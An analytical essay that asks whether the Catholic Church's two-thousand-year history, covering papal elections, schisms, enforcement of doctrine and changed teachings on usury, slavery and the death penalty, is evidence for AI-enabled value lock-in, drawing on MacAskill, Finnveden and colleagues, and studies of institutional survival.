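# The Catholic Church as evidence on institutional durability and value lock-in

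## Why the Church comes up in arguments about AI and lock-in

The Catholic Church is the largest Christian church, with about 1.4 billion members, and one of the oldest institutions still operating. It traces its origin to Jesus and his apostles in the first century. Its head is the pope, the bishop of Rome, whose office is called the papacy. Several thousand other bishops govern local districts called dioceses. At long intervals, the bishops meet in a general council to settle disputes over belief and discipline. Catholics count twenty-one such councils, from Nicaea in 325 to the Second Vatican Council, which closed in 1965. The pope and bishops claim the authority, called the magisterium, to rule on what the Bible means and what Catholics must believe. They maintain that the Church teaches today what the apostles taught.

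This claim and the Church's age have given it a small part in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers think that advanced AI could allow whoever controls it to fix a set of values for millions of years. They call this value lock-in, an idea the philosopher William MacAskill popularized in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A skeptic can object that human values have never stayed the same for long, and someone may respond by citing the Church, or Christianity and its scriptures, as evidence that people can keep values unchanged for 2,000 years.

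The question conflates three kinds of survival. An organisation survives as long as people keep filling its offices under rules that link each holder to the previous one. A text survives as long as people copy the same words. A set of values survives only if the people in charge still act on it by praising, forbidding and funding the same things their predecessors did.

A text, an institution and a set of values can each last without the others. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* mention the Roman poet Ovid, whose *Metamorphoses* describes how everything changes but claims that his own poetry will last. The poem has survived so far, but no organisation exists to promote Ovid's outlook and few people live by it. The economist Robin Hanson described the reverse case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that firms, clubs, cities and nations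 are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He did not list churches, but the Catholic Church, for example, has changed its rules on lending at interest since the Middle Ages while keeping the papacy and the Bible.

### The lock-in thesis

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the fullest case that lock-in is possible. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and it does not assume anything far beyond human ability.

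Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards. In "global value lock-in", that feature is the values of powerful actors. Before the event, they might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. The state need not be permanent, but to count, it must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

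Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave an earlier definition, based on whether key aspects of civilisation's future had become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid it because it requires deciding who counts as able to make the change, which is awkward if those in charge are machines designed to dislike change. MacAskill calls their definition the best he knows. His *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives a related reason for preferring it, which is that rulers might be fully able to change their society and never do so, and this is a central case of what people fear. On this definition, a pope's power to reverse a teaching matters less than how likely any pope is to try. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly locks in a first guess from a society that has thought for centuries and is unlikely to change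 its mind.

By this definition, the Church could not be an example of global value lock-in even if its values had never changed. Its two thousand years are at most a five-hundredth of the timescale in the definition, and the world's powerful actors have never all been Catholic. The Church might offer a smaller and shorter analogue, in which one organisation holds one set of values while its members die and the world around it changes.

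Finnveden and colleagues make three claims about what AGI would allow. The first is that an institution could use digital error correction to store a detailed specification of its values without losing any information. The simplest method is to keep several copies and take a majority vote on each digit. If each copy of a digit has a one per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong reading is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. The risk falls exponentially as copies are added. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, so the copies should be kept far enough apart that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all. Errors in hand-copied scripture are not independent, because a scribe who works from a faulty manuscript passes on its faults.

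The second claim is that AGI-based institutions could pursue the stored values competently and faithfully until an outside force stopped them or the values themselves called for a stop. AI systems would do the work that human officials do now, with resets and mutual checks to catch any that strayed. The third claim is that if most of the leading economic and military powers jointly founded such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and possibly trillions.

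They call the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less sure about faithful pursuit. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology and so meet few surprises. They put the chance that stability is feasible for a trillion years at no less than 20 per cent, and above 50 per cent if alien civilisations do not interfere. They are judging whether stability is possible, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would want it.

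The thesis doesn't depend on historical precedent, because it rests on properties of software, such as exact copying, that no human institution has had. Finnveden and colleagues survey history to defend the thesis against the objection that past governments were unstable. They attribute that instability to foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology and internal rebellion, and argue that it is weak evidence about governments run by AGI.

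### The Bible in *AGI and Lock-in*

The paper does not name the Catholic Church or the papacy, even in its notes. Its survey of instability explicitly covers sovereign states, defined broadly enough to include old empires and city-states. The cases include Nazi Germany, which lasted twelve of its promised thousand years, the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century, and the Soviet Union. The Church has outlived all three. Its omission does not weaken the paper's main argument, but it leaves a gap in the history, because a list of governments that fell cannot show what longer-lived institutions did differently.

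Religion plays several minor roles in the paper. Finnveden and colleagues include reverence for a particular religion among the goals they imagine someone storing. They cite the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, as a ruler who wanted lasting influence and failed to get it, since the old practices gradually came back after his death. They add in a note that monarchies may be more stable where subjects hold religious beliefs that justify the monarch's rule. They also use the printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread, as an example of a technology changing values. Protestantism spread at the expense of the Catholic Church, though they don't mention this in the passage.

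Finnveden and colleagues argue that writing greatly enlarged what a civilisation can remember, so people who could write, such as those who wrote the Bible, influence today's world more than people who lived before writing. But a text holds far less information than a mind. The biblical writers did not record enough of their views for anyone now to work out what they would have thought about moral dilemmas created by new technologies. To solve this, Finnveden and colleagues propose preserving a mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that has studied the values in depth, and putting new questions to it. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill's version of the idea is a supreme court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means.

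*AGI and Lock-in* uses the Bible to show both that a text can survive and that its survival can achieve only so much. Catholics would accept much of this. Their Church has never relied on scripture alone, and the magisterium, its teaching office, exists partly to answer questions that scripture leaves open. The magisterium is the kind of living interpreter that Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution needs, with the large difference that its members grow old, die and are replaced by people who think for themselves. A fair comparison with AI would therefore include the magisterium, which *AGI and Lock-in* does not discuss.

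### MacAskill's examples

MacAskill's book compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on an academic blog, says this image relies on the claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity", which it calls contentious. Christianity would be good evidence for that claim if its values had clearly formed early and then stayed rigid.

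*What We Owe the Future* develops the example of Confucianism at length. In the Warring States era, several schools of thought competed in China. The Qin state, influenced by the rival school of Legalism, conquered the country in 221 BC and suppressed the other schools, but its dynasty fell fifteen years later and Confucianism rose in its place. Chinese dynasties then upheld Confucianism until 1912. MacAskill writes that people from countries with a Confucian heritage still have distinctively Confucian views on what matters in life and how children should behave. If he is right, this is relevant evidence because it concerns what people believe and expect of one another, though it does not show that their views match those of the fourth century BC.

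A Happier World, a channel that makes films about effective altruism, gives Christianity thinner treatment in a video script based on the book. After telling the story of Confucianism, the script gives Christianity and Islam as further examples of value lock-in, and its only evidence is that the Bible and the Quran are still the best-selling books. Sales show that a text has survived and that people want to own it, but they don't show that the values people draw from it have stayed the same. Catholics and Protestants bought Bibles while killing one another over what the Bible required, and readers on both sides of the nineteenth-century dispute over slavery quoted from it.

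MacAskill also mentions that Hinduism and Buddhism converged on vegetarianism as a mark of moral integrity. He uses this example to make the point that several outcomes can be equally good at spreading through a culture yet differ greatly in moral worth, so it matters which one a society settles into. He does not use it as evidence of how long an institution can last.

The other example involves the papacy. In a passage of the book that Forethought's essay reprints, MacAskill recalls the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, by which Pope Innocent III set out to destroy Catharism, a dissenting Christian movement in southern France. MacAskill puts the number of Cathars killed at about 200,000 and says that Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. *The Albigensian Crusade and the Early Inquisitions into Heretical Depravity, 1208–1246* (2023), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press,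 confirms that Innocent proclaimed a crusade of "extermination" against the supposed heretics in 1208. But he died in 1216, and later popes, inquisitors and French kings finished the work, not Innocent himself as MacAskill's wording suggests. This makes the case more relevant to lock-in, because it shows an organisation pursuing an aim for well over a century after the death of the man who set it.

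MacAskill uses the crusade as evidence of motive. He argues that people in power have tried to crush rival beliefs so often that some are fairly likely to try again when AI gives them better tools. Failed attempts support this argument as much as successful ones. The same passage describes two English queens who tried to entrench opposing religions, so at least one of them had to fail. Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics.

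The 2025 essay uses religion again in two thought experiments about technology, not yet available, that would let people edit their own minds. A zealot might use it to make himself certain that his religion is true, so that no new evidence could ever change his belief. Someone else might adopt a preference to obey a favoured religious teacher, along with a preference to keep that preference.

Scripture also serves as a model for what AI might do. Religious practices and political institutions can last for centuries partly because people can store and copy scriptures and constitutions without alteration. With AI, a regime could also save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. These would preserve the willingness to act on the text, which scripture cannot supply, as well as the words. This version of the argument is more careful than the one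 from book sales because it treats copying as one of several causes of persistence and specifies what AI would add.

MacAskill's argument about lock-in does not depend on the Church having kept its values, and one of his premises suggests that it did not. In Forethought's essay, he grants that civilisation has been in constant flux and attributes this to the limits of past technology: people die, they cannot precisely determine the next generation's values, and they cannot set up institutions that will reliably represent their goals after death. A reviewer in Prospect likewise wrote that no civilisation has yet managed to future-proof its worldview. The Church is the obvious candidate for an exception. If it has carried its founders' goals through twenty centuries with only books, offices and ceremonies, then lock-in may need far less technology than MacAskill supposes. If it has not, its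 record fits his account of the past but does not show whether AI would make lock-in possible.

### An argument from the Church's age

Zach Freitas-Groff wrote *Want to Save the World?* (2019) for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Many of them want to influence the distant future. He asks which institutions last longest, puts religion high on the list, and gives the Catholic Church as his example. He writes that the Church is around 2,000 years old and that, though "it and its religion have changed", many of its core themes still shape society.

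He infers from this that anyone who cares more about how long a social change lasts than how quickly it happens should take religion seriously. The change he has in mind is a wider moral circle, in which people give weight to the interests of more beings, including animals. In the post's full title he tells readers to enter the priesthood, but his advice in the text is milder. He argues that outsiders who preach to religious communities will probably achieve little, so people who already belong to the major religions should work from within. He accepts as mostly true the objection that religion declines as people grow richer and better educated, but replies that religious people have more children, which could raise their share of the world's population in the coming decades.

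Freitas-Groff's plan works only if an old religion will continue to exist and people inside it can still change what it teaches about animals and future generations. He takes the Church's age as evidence that the organisation and some of its themes endure, but he also says explicitly that religion evolves. His argument does not involve AI or assume that the Church has kept its values fixed.

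## How the papacy has lasted, and what one survivor can show

Freitas-Groff and many others give the papacy's age as 2,000 years, based on the Church's own list of popes. The list runs from the apostle Peter, who by tradition died in Rome in the 60s, to Leo XIV, the 267th name, whom the cardinals elected in May 2025. Irenaeus, a bishop in Gaul, wrote the earliest surviving version around 180. Most historians doubt that the first few men on the list held the office. Around 96, the Christians of Rome wrote to those of Corinth as a community, without mentioning a bishop of their own. Early in the second century, Ignatius of Antioch insisted on obedience to bishops in his letters to other cities, but he mentioned no Roman bishop in his letter to Rome. Historians infer that a group of elders led the Roman church until about the middle of the second century, and that later writers turned the best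 remembered of them into a single line. If so, the office is closer to 1,900 years old, which is still far longer than any European dynasty has kept a throne.

### Choosing a pope

The average pope has reigned for about seven years, so the papacy has had to survive a change of ruler more than 260 times. For its first thousand years it had no settled way of choosing the next pope. The clergy and people of Rome elected their bishop, but emperors or local noble families often decided the result. Felix IV tried to avoid a contest in 530 by naming Boniface II as his successor. Most of the clergy elected someone else, and the dispute ended only because their candidate died within a month.

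Later popes added election rules one at a time, usually after something had gone wrong. In 1059 Nicholas II gave the leading role in choosing a pope to the cardinals, then the senior clergy of Rome and the dioceses around it. He did not set the majority they needed, and divided votes in 1130 and 1159 each produced two popes. Alexander III, elected in the disputed vote of 1159, spent most of his reign fighting rivals backed by the emperor. In 1179 he and the Third Lateran Council required a two-thirds majority, which made it hard for a faction to claim victory but let a minority easily block any candidate. After a vacancy of almost three years, Gregory X ruled in 1274 that the cardinals should be locked in. If they had not chosen a pope after three days, they would get one dish at each meal, and after five more days only bread, water and wine. A pope suspended the rule within two years, but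 Celestine V restored it in 1294 after another long vacancy.

Papal elections now follow John Paul II's *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), which later popes have amended. Only cardinals who were under eighty when the vacancy began may vote, by secret ballot and in seclusion inside the Vatican. John Paul II abolished two older methods, election by spontaneous acclamation and delegation to a small committee, partly because he wanted each elector to take personal responsibility. He also let the cardinals choose to elect by simple majority after some thirty failed ballots. Benedict XVI removed that option in 2007, so they now always need two-thirds.

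Much of the law limits what the cardinals can do while there is no pope. They handle ordinary business and swear to keep the rules. They cannot change any papal law, least of all the law on elections, and John Paul II declared any attempt void in advance. They also cannot bind the next pope. In 1352 the cardinals swore that whichever of them became pope would share power with the rest. Innocent VI was elected and annulled the agreement, and John Paul II's law forbids such pacts.

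A living pope, by contrast, can change the election procedure whenever he likes. John Paul II called this "an indisputable principle". His election law capped the number of electors at 120, yet Francis appointed more, and 133 took part in 2025. According to Catholic World Report's *2025 conclave to be largest in Catholic Church's history* (2025), they could all vote because another clause of that law gives the right to every cardinal whom a pope has formally created and announced. The rules are therefore far better at protecting a new pope from his electors than at making him follow his predecessor's wishes.

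Celibacy keeps the papacy from being inherited. The Second Lateran Council declared the marriages of priests void in 1139, so a pope can have no lawful son to succeed him. Because the office is elective, it cannot run out of heirs as a dynasty can, and no family can own it. Popes still favoured other relatives. Sixtus IV made several of his nephews cardinals, and one of them became Pope Julius II in 1503. Innocent XII banned such favouritism only in 1692. Celibacy also forces the Church to recruit each generation of its leaders from families it does not control.

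### How far popes can pass on their views

Each pope names cardinals who will help choose a later pope, so one might expect the office to stay with like-minded men. The last two conclaves (papal elections) allow a rough test of this.

FOX6's *Choosing a pope* reports that 115 cardinals voted in 2013, of whom Benedict XVI had named 67 (58 per cent) and John Paul II 48 (42 per cent). A candidate needed 77 votes, so any 39 cardinals could block him. John Paul II's appointees were still numerous enough to do that eight years after his death. In 2025, Francis had named 108 of the 133 electors (81 per cent), Benedict 20 (15 per cent) and John Paul II five (4 per cent), according to ABS-CBN's *Papal conclave by the numbers*. The winner needed 89 votes, so Francis's appointees could have elected a pope on their own, and the other 25 electors were too few to block a candidate.

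Few popes reign long enough to appoint two-thirds of the cardinal electors. Francis's appointees passed that share in September 2023, ten and a half years after his election, according to The Christian Century.

The 2013 conclave does not suggest that popes tightly control who succeeds them. Two popes with similar views, John Paul II and Benedict, had appointed all the electors. Benedict had been John Paul's chief doctrinal official for more than twenty years. Yet the electors chose Francis, who revised the official teaching on the death penalty and, in 2021, restricted the old Latin Mass that Benedict had made widely available in 2007. It is too early to say much about the 2025 conclave. Francis had made the future Leo XIV a cardinal and put him in charge of the office that helps to select bishops. But ABC News' *Vatican declares Society of St. Pius X in schism, excommunicates bishops* (2026)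 describes Leo as reaching out to conservatives and traditionalists, many of whom Francis had alienated.

Two elections are a small sample and the ballots are secret, so the percentages measure a pope's opportunity to shape the result, not his success. One limit on his influence is that when he selects cardinals for pastoral experience in remote countries, he also gets whatever other opinions they hold. Francis chose many pastors "in his image", according to *Conclave voters urged to elect a pope who seeks unity*, a news report on the 2025 conclave. He also chose them from places such as Mongolia and Tonga that had never had a cardinal, and many of the electors first met only days before the vote.

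The system does narrow the range of electors. In 2025 their average age was seventy, and all had made their careers in the clergy. This makes an abrupt break unlikely, but small changes can still accumulate, because each pope chooses electors according to his own views and has no fixed original to check them against. Restoring a stored mind, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, would remove that problem.

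### When the office nearly failed

Clement IV died in the Italian town of Viterbo in November 1268, and the cardinals, divided over French power in Italy, took two years and nine months to replace him. The town's officials shut them in the bishop's palace, reduced their food and, according to the traditional account, removed the roof. The cardinals finally left the decision to six of them, who chose an archdeacon then on crusade in Acre. He became Gregory X, and in 1274 he made confining the cardinals and reducing their food part of the law on papal elections.

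The crisis of 1378 was worse, because the electoral rules could not settle it. The cardinals elected Urban VI while a Roman crowd outside demanded an Italian. A few months later most of the same cardinals declared that they had voted in fear, and elected Clement VII, who settled in Avignon. Each man had a college of cardinals to elect his successors, and the kingdoms of Europe were divided over which pope to support. In 1409 a council at Pisa elected another pope to replace both, but neither gave way, so three men now claimed the papacy.

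The Council of Constance, which opened in 1414 under pressure from the German king Sigismund, ended the dispute. In 1415 it decreed that its authority came directly from Christ and that even a pope had to obey it. It then deposed John XXIII, the pope of the Pisan line, and accepted the resignation of Gregory XII, the Roman claimant. In 1417 it deposed Benedict XIII of Avignon, who never accepted the decision. To prevent another contested result, the council added thirty delegates from five "nations" to the 23 cardinals, and together they elected Martin V. The papacy therefore owes its survival partly to outside pressure and to a principle that later popes rejected, that a council could overrule them. The official list of popes is unbroken partly because of a later judgement that the Roman claimants were the true popes. Because that list excludes the Pisan John XXIII, Angelo Roncalli could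 take the same name and number in 1958.

French troops occupied Rome in 1798 and carried off Pius VI, who died a prisoner in France the next year. Many people thought the papacy was finished. Pius had relaxed the election rules so that the cardinals could meet outside Rome, and in 1800 they elected Pius VII in Venice, under Austrian protection. The papacy could continue without Rome or its usual election procedure as long as enough cardinals were free to meet.

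In 1870 the Italian army took Rome, the last remaining part of the Papal States, a territory in central Italy that popes had ruled for more than a thousand years. If the papacy is counted as a government, it ended that year, like the fallen states in Finnveden and colleagues' survey. Its religious authority continued, and a 1929 treaty gave the pope the tiny state of Vatican City. His power within the Church was also growing. The 1917 code of church law stated that the pope freely appoints bishops, whom kings and local chapters of clergy had often chosen. Kollman (2014), in *Church*, treats such centralisation as a pattern in the Church's history, one that the leaders of its parts repeatedly agreed to.

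### Survival by losing members

The papacy has also survived by separating from people who would not obey it. In 1054 a papal envoy and the patriarch of Constantinople excommunicated each other, barring each other from the sacraments. Historians treat this as one step in a slow separation that left most eastern Christians outside the pope's authority. In the sixteenth century, much of northern Europe broke with the papacy during the Reformation.

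A schism can make the church that remains look more constant than it was. When those who object to a decision leave, the views shared by those who stay then seem to be what the whole Church always held. The people who leave often claim to be the faithful ones. Orthodox and Protestant churches both trace themselves to the apostles, and they are part of the same two thousand years of history.

A smaller case, which arose in July 2026, involves the Society of St Pius X. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre founded the Society in 1970 to oppose the reforms of the Second Vatican Council, which it regards as full of errors. In 1988 he consecrated four bishops without the pope's consent, and Rome excommunicated all five men. Benedict XVI lifted the surviving bishops' excommunications in 2009. Francis allowed the Society's priests to hear valid confessions in 2015 and, with a local bishop's permission, to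 officiate at marriages in 2017, according to WNYC's *What to know about the Society of St. Pius X*.

By 2026 the Society had only two bishops left, as Religion Watch's *Speaking different languages* (2026) notes. Bishops ordain priests and consecrate other bishops, so without new ones the Society would eventually have been unable to replace its clergy. On 1 July, despite an appeal from Leo XIV, the two consecrated four more at the Society's seminary in Switzerland. The next day Rome excommunicated all six for what Vatican News' *Excommunication decreed for Lefebvrite episcopal ordinations* (2026) quotes as "an act of a schismatic nature". Rome also declared the Society in schism and its priests and formal adherents excommunicated. ABC News reports that the Society has 751 priests by its own count, fewer than one in 500 of the world's Catholic priests, so the split hardly threatens the papacy.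 But it gives the Society its own succession of bishops to uphold the claim that Rome is the party that changed.

### What other old organisations show

A single history cannot show which of these arrangements kept the papacy alive. For that, one needs comparable organisations, including ones that failed.

Rost, Inauen and colleagues come closest in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (2008). They collected all 133 Benedictine abbeys known to have existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, including those that closed. The average life was 604 years. They then ignored temporary closures and the years before 1000, and counted an abbey refounded after a complete closure as a new one. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years, 25 of which were still open.

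Outside forces, chiefly the Reformation and the seizure of church property by governments, closed 79 of the 150 abbeys. Six closed voluntarily. Another 40, about a quarter, closed through what economists call agency problems, in which the people running an organisation serve themselves rather than its purpose. Of these, 20 collapsed through mismanagement, nine lost control to others, for example in a hostile takeover, and 11 became collegiate churches, whose clergy could own private property. The abbeys closed by outside forces had lasted 568 years on average, compared with roughly 310 to 390 years for the groups with agency problems.

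Rost and colleagues credit the abbeys' long lives to their governance. Monks elected their abbot and stayed in one house for life, a written rule gave them a standard to return to after lapses, and outside visitors inspected them. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on lifespans, because Rost and colleagues did not compare the abbeys with organisations in the same region that lacked these features. They also grant that an abbey's wealth or bad reputation may have encouraged governments to close it, so bad management may have contributed to more than a quarter of the closures. The cut-off at the year 1000 also excludes fourteen early houses, all of which had closed by 1027, before reaching three hundred years.

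Rost and colleagues count an abbey as ending when it becomes a collegiate church, because its way of life has changed. They therefore record the end of Ellwangen, an abbey founded in 764, as 1460, although it carried on as a collegiate church until 1802. The usual count of the papacy's years is more lenient, and treats the vacancies, the rival popes and the loss of a state as interruptions in one continuous history.

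Hanusch and Biermann (2020), in *Deep-time organizations*, studied some of the world's oldest existing organisations, including the Catholic Church, Sweden's central bank and the Japanese imperial house. Florian Ulrich Jehn, who summarised the work for effective altruists, says they picked each of the twelve organisations as the oldest in its field. They drew twelve design principles from these cases for institutions that need to last. The principles include tying the organisation to a public purpose, restricting who can join or lead it, and keeping the support of elites and states.

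These principles may be good advice, but the sample cannot show it, because plenty of organisations that died may also have had a public purpose and powerful friends. Jehn warns of sampling bias and adds that the principles leave out the use of force against rivals, which he thinks helped both the Church and the imperial house. Sampling bias is also a problem for a figure in Alexander Rose's *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, which reports that 23 per cent of 1,000 companies more than 300 years old are in the alcohol business. To tell whether brewing helps a firm last, we would also need to know how many brewers started and failed.

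This is survivorship bias, and it has misled scholars of modern institutions too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, argues that her field overestimated how robust these organisations are by studying survivors such as NATO and neglecting alliances that dissolved. She followed all 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2006 and found that 216 had ended.

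### What the papacy's age says about the next million years

An institution's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in a given year, provided that it has lasted until then. The 150 abbeys existed for a combined 69,450 years or so, and 125 closed, which is one closure for every 555 years of an abbey's existence. If many institutions each faced a constant hazard of 1 in 500 a year, a round number close to the abbeys' rate, the chance of any one lasting 2,000 years would be e<sup>−2000/500</sup>, or e<sup>−4</sup>, which is about 1.8 per cent. Of 1,000 such institutions, about 18 would last that long, even if none was more durable than the others.

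Running the calculation in reverse gives an upper bound on the hazard of an institution that has lasted 2,000 years. The usual 95 per cent bound is the hazard at which an institution would last that long only 5 per cent of the time. Solving e<sup>−2000h</sup> = 0.05 gives h ≈ 3/2000, or 0.15 per cent a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the bound is about three divided by the number of years. Dating the papacy from the mid-second century raises the bound only to 0.16 per cent.

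Lock-in has to last far longer than the papacy has. To have an even chance of surviving just one million years, an institution needs a constant hazard of about 0.00007 per cent a year (0.693 divided by a million), some 2,000 times lower than the bound of 0.15 per cent. At 0.15 per cent, it would have an even chance of ending within about 460 years. The papacy's record is compatible with either figure, so we can learn almost nothing from it about which is closer to the truth.

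Even the bound of 0.15 per cent is too low, because the rule of three assumes that someone chose the institution before knowing how it would fare, and people choose the Church because it lasted. In the imaginary group of 1,000, each of the 18 survivors has lasted 2,000 years, so the rule would put each one's hazard at no more than 0.15 per cent, when the true hazard is 0.2 per cent. How far to correct for this depends on how many comparable bodies began, which nobody knows. One that failed was the Manichaean church, which had its own head, bishops and scriptures from the third century and disappeared after about a thousand years. The Church's record is still evidence against a hazard as high as 1 per cent a year, because at that rate only about one institution in 500 million would last 2,000 years, and there were never that many to choose from.

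A defender of the Church as a precedent can reply that hazard is unlikely to be constant. Old institutions may have built up wealth, loyalty and experience, and the fragile ones will already have died. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data fit this, since the risk of termination was highest in the first three decades of an organisation's life and levelled off at around fifty years. If the yearly hazard is one divided by the institution's age, it falls from 1 in 100 after a century to 1 in 2,000 for the Church today. The chance of surviving another million years is then 2,000/1,002,000, or about 0.2 per cent. That is still small, but far higher than a constant yearly hazard of 0.15 per cent would allow.

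The abbeys also suggest that age can protect an institution only so far. Of the 125 closures Rost and colleagues recorded, 48 came in 1802 and 1803, when German governments took over church lands. Benediktbeuern and Tegernsee, each more than a thousand years old, closed along with houses founded centuries later.

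## How Catholic doctrine is held fixed and how it has changed

An unbroken line of popes does not guarantee unchanged doctrine. Catholics believe that the doctrine has nonetheless stayed the same, because the apostles received the whole of God's revelation and later bishops can only pass it on and explain it. The First Vatican Council (1869–70), in a passage that Catholic Online reproduces, called the faith a deposit that the Church must guard, and denied that it was "a philosophical discovery to be improved upon by human talent".

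### What fixes a doctrine

The oldest safeguard is a closed list of scriptures. The Council of Trent settled the Catholic list in 1546, at 73 books by the usual count, and made the Vulgate, a Latin translation, the standard text. The wording was harder to fix than the list. Sixtus V published an official Vulgate in 1590, but it was so faulty that the cardinals withdrew it after his death that summer, and Clement VIII issued a replacement in 1592.

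Creeds, short statements of belief that congregations recite aloud, protect a smaller body of doctrine because millions of people know the words by heart and would notice a change.

Most Catholic teaching is in neither the Bible nor a creed, and how firmly it is protected from change depends on its rank. *Commentary on the Profession of Faith* (Bertone and Ratzinger, 1998) sets out the current ranks on behalf of the Vatican's doctrinal office, which Ratzinger led before he became Benedict XVI. The highest rank is dogma, which the Church teaches as divinely revealed. Examples include the articles of the creed, papal infallibility and the grave immorality of deliberately killing an innocent person. The second rank is definitive teaching, which the Church considers inseparable from revelation but has not declared to be revealed. Examples include the male-only priesthood and the wrongness of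 euthanasia. Catholics must accept teaching of both ranks irrevocably. Other teaching on faith and morals is non-definitive. Catholics owe it "religious submission of will and intellect", but the Church can revise it.

Under this scheme, a teaching can be moved to a higher grade but not to a lower one. Bertone and Ratzinger write that papal infallibility was already definitive teaching before the council of 1870 made it dogma, and that the male-only priesthood might one day become dogma too.

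A general council or a pope can make a teaching irrevocable by solemnly defining it. Under the 1870 definition of infallibility, a pope does this only when he speaks as pastor and teacher of all Christians, uses his full apostolic authority, and defines a doctrine of faith or morals that the whole Church must hold. Catholics generally agree on only two papal cases, according to a Lutheran–Catholic statement quoted by OnePeterFive, a traditionalist site. Both concern Mary: her conception without original sin (1854) and her bodily assumption into heaven (1950). Only one sentence of each defining document is infallible, as Catholic Answers' *Infallibility 101* explains.

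Bishops can also teach infallibly without such an act, through what is called the ordinary and universal magisterium. They do so, even while dispersed around the world, when they and the pope agree that Catholics must hold a doctrine definitively. Bertone and Ratzinger add that this agreement can extend across generations, and that the bishops' intention need only be clear from their words and the context. The theologian Richard Gaillardetz notes that this form of teaching has caused considerable controversy since the Second Vatican Council.

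### Enforcement

Popes once enforced doctrine much more harshly than they do now. Paul III founded the Roman Inquisition in 1542 to try heretics, and it handed the unrepentant to the civil authorities for execution. In 1600 those authorities burned Giordano Bruno, a philosopher and former friar, in Rome. From 1559 popes also published an Index of books that Catholics could not read without permission. The Vatican ended the Index's legal force in 1966, although bishops still vet catechisms and some religious textbooks.

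The Inquisition's successor, long known as the Holy Office, is now the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. *To Promote and Safeguard the Faith* (2015), published under the office's previous name, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, describes how it reads theological journals from around the world and meets bishops' doctrinal commissions. The office can still stop someone from teaching as a Catholic theologian, as it did with Hans Küng in 1979 after he questioned infallibility.

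The Church still requires some Catholics to swear to its doctrine, but the wording has changed. In 1910 Pius X began requiring clergy and seminary professors to swear to reject "modernism", a label for attempts to adapt doctrine to modern thought. The Vatican replaced that oath in 1967 with a brief formula. The present version, from 1989, consists of the creed and a paragraph for each level of authority a teaching can have. National Catholic Reporter (1998) lists parish pastors, seminary professors, future deacons and university teachers of faith or morals among those who must make this profession, which most lay Catholics never make.

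John Paul II added a penalty in 1998 for people who persistently reject definitive teaching. Crisis Magazine's *Ad Tuendam Fidem* defends the law against the theologian Richard McBrien, who complained that Rome was "smudging" the line between infallible and other teaching. Rome also still has excommunication, as in the case of the Society of St Pius X in July 2026, but it no longer leads to the loss of property or life. These powers still give Rome a good deal of control over who teaches in its name, but very little over what other Catholics read or believe.

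### Four teachings that changed

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text | Rank | The Church's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending at interest | Council of Vienne, 1311–12: punish as a heretic anyone who insists that usury is no sin. *Vix pervenit*, 1745: any gain from the loan itself is usury | Code of church law, 1917: lenders may charge the legal rate unless it is clearly excessive | Earlier: council decree; papal letter. Later: law | The principle stands, but lenders can have other grounds for a charge |
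| Slavery | *Romanus Pontifex*, 1455: the Portuguese may enslave non-Christians. Holy Office, 1866: slavery is not in itself against natural or divine law | *Gaudium et spes*, 1965: slavery is an "infamy". Vatican statement, 2023: rejects the "doctrine of discovery" | Earlier: papal grant; office instruction. Later: non-definitive council teaching; office statement | The 1455 grant never expressed the faith; understanding of human dignity grew |
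| Religious liberty | *Quanta cura* and the Syllabus of Errors, 1864: condemn a general right to freedom of worship | *Dignitatis humanae*, 1965: everyone has a right to religious freedom | Earlier: papal letter, rank disputed; list of errors. Later: non-definitive council teaching | The council developed earlier popes' teaching on human rights |
| Capital punishment | Roman Catechism, 1566: its just use obeys the commandment against murder | Catechism as revised in 2018: it is "inadmissible" | Both: non-definitive teaching in a papally approved catechism | An authentic development that contradicts nothing earlier |

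Medieval theologians defined usury as a charge for lending something that the borrower uses up, such as grain or money. They reasoned that a lender who asked for more than he had lent was selling the same thing twice. Benedict XIV upheld the ban on usury in *Vix pervenit*, even when the charge was small or the borrower was rich. But he accepted that a lender could claim compensation on grounds outside the loan itself, such as a loss that lending had caused him. In 1830 the Holy Office told confessors not to trouble people who charged the legal rate, and in 1917 that tolerance became church law. Benedict's principle still formally stands, but Catholics charge and pay interest like everyone else.

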